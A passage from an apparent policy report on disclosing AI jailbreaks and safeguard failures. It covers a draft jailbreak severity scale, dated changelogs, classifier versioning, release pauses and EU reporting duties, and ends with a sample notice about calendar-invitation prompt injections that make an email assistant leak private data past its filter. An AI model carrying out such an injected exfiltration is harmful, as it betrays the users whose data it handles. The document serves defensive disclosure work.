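The same follow-up post contains an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"). Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
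- breadth, which is how many different attacks the same technique works for
- ease of weaponization, which is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, which is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The scorers add up the four ratings to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, they stop there and the jailbreak is CJS-0 however broad or easy it is. Scorers can raise the provisional level, for instance if no fix is in sight or the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

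Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find that flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone did the same today, the gain would be rated zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The flaw still has a CVSS base score of 10, because CVSS rates the damage a flaw can do, while CJS rates what a jailbreak adds to the attacker's abilities.

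Measuring what a jailbreak adds beyond the tools already available keeps developers from overreacting to information that anyone can look up. But those tools include other companies' AI models. If several developers release models with the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing. A jailbreak's rating can also drop from critical to informational without anyone fixing it. Developers should therefore date a statement such as "no critical jailbreak" and say which tools they used for comparison.

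The scale would have narrowed the argument over Fable 5 without settling it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass gave no capability gain, which makes it CJS-0, while on the officials' account it would have scored high on both gain and breadth. The remaining question would have been whether other available models could do the same, which a neutral laboratory could probably have answered in a few days.

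The levels also need firmer definitions. Anthropic intends each to be "several times more serious than the last". If "several" means three, a critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a low one, and if it means five, 125 times. The summary of the Fable 5.1 card already relies on the scale in its statement about "critical severity" jailbreaks, and finding a CJS-3 wouldn't contradict that statement.

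Compared with CVSS and CVE, the draft lacks several things that let outsiders check a rating.

| | Software flaws | Jailbreaks under the CJS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores | The vendor, and often others such as the US vulnerability database | Not assigned to an independent scorer |
| Working shown | Answers normally printed beside the score | No requirement to publish the four ratings |
| Public register | CVE | None |
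| Harm to the product's own users | Yes, including some prompt injections | Outside the scale, which covers help with cyberattacks |

Independent scoring matters most, because the floor gives less protection than it seems to. A developer can't lower the total, but if it scores its own jailbreaks, it can still score each axis in its own favour, and a single zero for capability gain ends the process. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei has called for mandatory testing of models by government agencies or organisations they license. These testers could also score jailbreaks. The record of CVSS suggests their scores would vary, but an honest disagreement between two published scores is more informative than one score from the company being judged.

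A public register could list each jailbreak's identifier, date, affected products, level and status without describing the technique. Researchers could then see whether a developer keeps having the same problem, and customers could check a rumour against the register instead of relying on one side's account in the press.

### Corrections with dates on them

A system card is the natural place for a lasting record of corrections. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 has a dated changelog at the front, which lists changes made on June 11 and June 25, including the corrected risk label in the summary. Anthropic also added a changelog to the Sonnet 5 card in July, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), an entry from a service that tracks changes to company documents.

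That entry also shows why a human-written changelog is necessary. The tracker counted 251 modified sentences, but only one added and one removed. Many of the modifications were changes to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, so a changed risk estimate would be hard to find among them. Anthropic's own June 11 entry has a milder version of this problem, because it lists the replacement of a safeguard alongside a switch to American spelling. Corrections that could change a reader's decision should have their own heading, with the old wording beside the new.

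Anthropic published the June 25 corrections while Fable 5 was off the market, but the changelog doesn't mention the bypass. The summary still calls the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult" to break. Anthropic may have thought this was still true, and by its own assessment it was. Readers would still want to know that the company had reconsidered the sentence after Amazon's report and decided to keep it.

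The launch post needed updating more urgently because more people read it. Anthropic added notices at the top about the suspension and the return, but its only dated edit to the text itself was to credit a company for gene-therapy data. New readers still see the claim that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, although the classifier added for the return blocks harmless requests more often.

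Developers could avoid some of this confusion by giving safeguards version numbers. A software advisory can identify the affected releases as "versions 2.0 to 2.14", but Fable 5 kept its name when Anthropic changed its cybersecurity classifier in June and its biology classifier in August. According to the Fable 5.1 card, the new model will have fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had "at launch". That comparison doesn't help someone who started using Fable 5 in July, after the cybersecurity classifier had become stricter. With version numbers, developers could report each miss rate with the classifier version they tested and withdraw the rate when they replace that version.

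### Holding a model back

Sometimes an honest developer has to say that the safeguard isn't good enough for the next product. On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson's article conflates this pause with a separate delay, announced the same day, of at least six weeks in training the next model. Ortutay reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay.

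The release pause follows from the definition of risk. If a new model can do more damage, the same miss rate leaves a larger residual risk, so a classifier that was adequate for the last model may be inadequate for the next. Withholding the model also removes the hazard instead of guarding against it, which the safety standards prefer. Pausing a release costs money, and Anthropic had been a listed company for 11 days, so both investors and users had reason to take the admission seriously.

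Even so, readers can't tell how far below the standard the classifiers were, because the quoted passage gives neither a miss rate nor a target. When the pause ends, they won't know whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered the target. OpenAI's rule for removing "Elevated Risk" labels has the same problem. Anthropic could publish the target before it resumes releases. It could also tell customers whether the shortfall affects the models already on sale, so that they don't have to infer the answer. Those models may well be unaffected, since Amodei's point concerned more capable ones.

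### How much detail to publish

Developers often object that detailed statements help attackers, and some details do. If a developer publishes a working jailbreak prompt, anyone can copy it. A hint about where a classifier is weak saves an attacker time, and may save more than it would against ordinary software, because a technique that works on one company's model sometimes works on another's. Under the CJS scale, publishing a technique raises the severity of the jailbreak because it makes the technique easier to find.

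There is a good case for sharing jailbreak prompts only with other developers and testers. The security community usually argues that defenders gain more from disclosure than attackers do. Anthropic makes this argument for software vulnerabilities, while acknowledging that attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports and patches. The argument assumes that defenders need the details to protect themselves, but with a jailbreak they mostly don't, because the developer fixes it on its own servers and an ordinary user could do nothing useful with the prompt.

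Users need some details of a prompt injection. Someone who knows that the danger comes from calendar invitations can stop the agent from reading them without seeing the malicious text. A developer can decide whether to publish each detail by asking whether it would change what an honest reader does. Under this test, the developer would nearly always publish the affected products, the dates, the severity and the precaution, and withhold the exact wording of the attack.

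Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge conflicting claims. During the Fable 5 dispute, people had to choose between believing anonymous officials and believing a company with a stake in the outcome. A published rating on each axis would have helped them without revealing the technique. According to Nolan, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the controls might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. If reporting a flaw can take a product off the market within a day, companies will be tempted to look less hard for flaws. Coordinated disclosure reduces that temptation by giving the company time to respond, provided that the deadline is enforced.

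Since September 11, 2026, the European Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. They must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain what those users can do about it. The Act will later also require manufacturers to inform users about foreseeable risks.

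The duty applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. Hijacking someone's installed coding agent with a prompt injection seems to qualify. A researcher's demonstration doesn't, and a jailbreak by a customer using their own account probably doesn't either. The Amazon bypass would therefore not have triggered the duty unless an attacker had used it on a system without the owner's permission.

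From December 2027, the act will also bar manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, this means that a developer that publishes an attack success rate of 2% has admitted to having one. That reading would perversely reward developers for not measuring, so regulators will need something like Microsoft's distinction, which counts a new way around a boundary as a vulnerability but not a known miss rate in an extra layer of protection.

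A notice that follows these rules can be short. Suppose someone finds a way to attack the invented email assistant from the earlier example:

> We first published this notice on November 3 and updated it on November 10. From October 1 to November 5, a specially written calendar invitation could make your assistant send private information past Outbox Check. The new version of Outbox Check blocked 194 of 200 such invitations in our tests. We have not tested it on other forms of the attack. We recommend reviewing the replies your assistant sent to outside invitations during that period. If you handle confidential work, we also recommend turning off automatic replies to invitations. [Outside firm] rated the severity as high. [Name] reported the problem.

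The company published the first version two days before the fix, because users could already protect themselves by turning off automatic replies. An attacker learns from that version that invitations are worth trying, but not what to write in one. The company also has to change the setup screen, because most new users will see it and never read the notice. The screen still says that Outbox Check misses 8% of leaks. That figure comes from ordinary work emails and may still be correct for them, so the company should keep it and add that deliberate attacks can succeed more often.
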